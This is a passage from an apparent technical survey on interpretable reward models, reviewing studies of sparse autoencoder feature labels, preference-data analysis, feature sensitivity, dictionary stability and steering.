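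Liu and colleagues took names for the top ten truthfulness features from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of automatic labels. Four seemed related to judging whether a statement is correct, such as "negation or disagreement" and "WRONG, untrue remarks". However, these labels describe when a feature is active, while the scoring network receives a projection, which is usually nonzero even when the feature is inactive. A reply with no untrue remarks can still have a projection of 0.3 or −0.5 on the "WRONG, untrue remarks" direction. The network's hidden layer then combines all 256 projections, so no single weight shows what a feature contributes. Liu and colleagues could have avoided the mismatch between labels and projections by using the features' activity directly, which would have lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

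### Describing what preference data reward

Readable features can also describe a dataset before anyone trains a reward model on it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the differences between the embeddings of two replies to the same prompt. Each feature therefore describes a way the replies differ, and a language model names it. The features show what the dataset could reveal about people's preferences, and a regression on people's choices shows what they actually preferred.

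Across seven datasets, a few of these features accounted for most of the accuracy that an opaque model could achieve. Preferences varied with the setting. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while the annotators of two chatbot datasets, including PRISM, disliked them. Users of the chatbot comparison site LMArena tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic replies. After the researchers relabelled such examples, the trained model's safety improved by 37% with no loss in general performance. This is better evidence for the names than a list of plausible examples, because the researchers used a name to choose an intervention and it had the intended effect.

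Movva and colleagues also found that personal weights on subjective features improved predictions on Community Alignment. Reward Basis Decomposition found no benefit from individual weights on the same dataset. The two studies used different features and fitted the weights differently, so both results could be right.

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, studied what a language model learns from preference data. They kept the model fixed and trained a small adapter that could only strengthen or weaken the features of a sparse autoencoder. An automatic procedure then used the features' labels to identify two groups: style features, which concern matters such as lists, punctuation and formatting, and alignment features, which concern matters such as ethics, safety and honesty. The researchers switched off the adapter's changes to each group and measured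 how much worse the model fitted the preferences. In the table, a lower loss means a better fit.

| | 2-billion-parameter model | 9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Without changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Without changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |

In both models, the adapter relied more on style features than on alignment features, though the gap was narrower in the larger model. This agrees with the evidence that reward models respond to length and lists. The comparison depends on sorting thousands of features correctly by their labels, but agreement with manual sorting ranged from 0.45 to 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

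The labels also seem to leave out some of what the features do. Adding the adapter cut the larger model's score on a school maths test from 76% to 0%. Ferrao and colleagues suggest that features useful for fitting preferences are entangled with features needed for maths.

### Whether a feature is active when its label applies

Automatic labels usually come with an automatic score. A language model writes a description of a feature from examples, then the same model or another one uses the description to predict which new passages activate the feature. This resembles the test in which people use a label to predict a coordinate's value, and it catches labels that are plainly wrong. But a feature can score well and still be inactive on much of the text that fits its description. If a "harmful advice" feature in a reward model responds to only half of all harmful advice, the penalty would not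 apply to the other half.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how reliably features in ordinary language models activate on passages similar to those that already activate them. For each feature, they gave 15 activating passages to GPT-4.1-mini and asked for ten new ones of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. In a dictionary of about a million features, 1,347 of the features they tested had good labels, with scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less.

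The new passages don't seem to have caused the failures. People who didn't know where each passage came from rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

One known cause is absorption. Suppose a dictionary contains features for maths and algebra. Training rewards the dictionary for using few features at a time, so the maths feature may stay inactive whenever the algebra feature is active. The label "maths" then means "maths other than algebra". Larger dictionaries have more specialised features like the algebra one, which may help explain why average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

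The real figures are probably worse, because Tian and colleagues tested only features that were fairly common and still responded to shortened passages. This excluded 79% of features in the largest dictionaries. They also left the labels out of their instructions to GPT-4.1-mini, because in early trials, adding automatic descriptions made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. The descriptions were sometimes too general, and a designer who relied on such a label alone would expect the feature to respond in more cases than it does.

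### Whether another dictionary has the same features

A name is also less informative if a second autoencoder, trained in the same way, would have led to a different set of names. Paulo and Belrose found that retraining with a new random seed often changes many of the features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data instead. They compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with one trained on 500 million.

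They paired the features of the two dictionaries one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosines exceeded 0.7. The table gives the proportion of shared features for two types of autoencoder trained on the language model Gemma 2.

| Training data | BatchTopK autoencoder | ReLU autoencoder |
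|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million tokens | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million tokens | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Even with a tenth of the full data, fewer than half the features were shared. Yet the runs with less data reconstructed the embeddings almost as well, and their labels were often just as accurate. For one ReLU dictionary of 16,000 features, the label score was 0.703 with 5 million tokens and 0.712 with 500 million. Good labels therefore don't show that a dictionary's features are the only sensible way to divide up an embedding, since two dictionaries can describe the same embedding in different but equally readable terms.

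A looser comparison can hide this. In the BatchTopK dictionary trained on 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings agreed on a partner for 67% of features, but only 2.2% met the stricter test. Features paired this way can respond to unrelated text. In the ReLU autoencoders, for example, one feature in the smaller run responded to medical terms, especially about cancer, while its agreed partner in the full run responded to mathematical expressions and code. Their average cosine was between 0.4 and 0.6. In a pair with a cosine above 0.8, both features responded to comparative words, such as those followed by "than".

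Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the two dictionaries converge as the data grow, but only under certain assumptions. One is that the best possible autoencoder has a unique set of features, apart from their order. If that assumption is false, the autoencoder has the same identifiability problem that affects preference comparisons, and more data can't solve it.

### Whether readable features are better for steering

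Designers often want names for features so that they can steer a model, which means changing its behaviour by strengthening or weakening a chosen feature. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders with more readable features are better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders of five types on three language models and measured each autoencoder's readability by its average label score. To measure steering, they strengthened features while the language model answered instructions, and had another model judge whether each answer expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

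The rank correlation between readability and steering was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the more readable of two randomly chosen autoencoders is also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was higher, at 0.54, among autoencoders that allowed only about 50 active features at once. Among those that allowed about 520, it was −0.22, which was not distinguishable from zero.

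Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the language model's confidence in its next word. This improved steering scores by an average of 53% over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected features, the correlation with readability fell to about zero. A feature with a clear label may have little influence on what the model writes next, so a designer has to test its effects separately.

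These correlations compare whole autoencoders, so they don't show whether a readable feature steers better than an obscure one from the same autoencoder. Steering a chatbot is also harder to predict than editing a reward model like SARM. A strengthened feature in a chatbot passes through many more layers before it affects the text, whereas in SARM the change in reward equals the change in weight multiplied by the feature's activity. The main risk in editing SARM is that the feature is active on the wrong replies, or inactive on some of the right ones.
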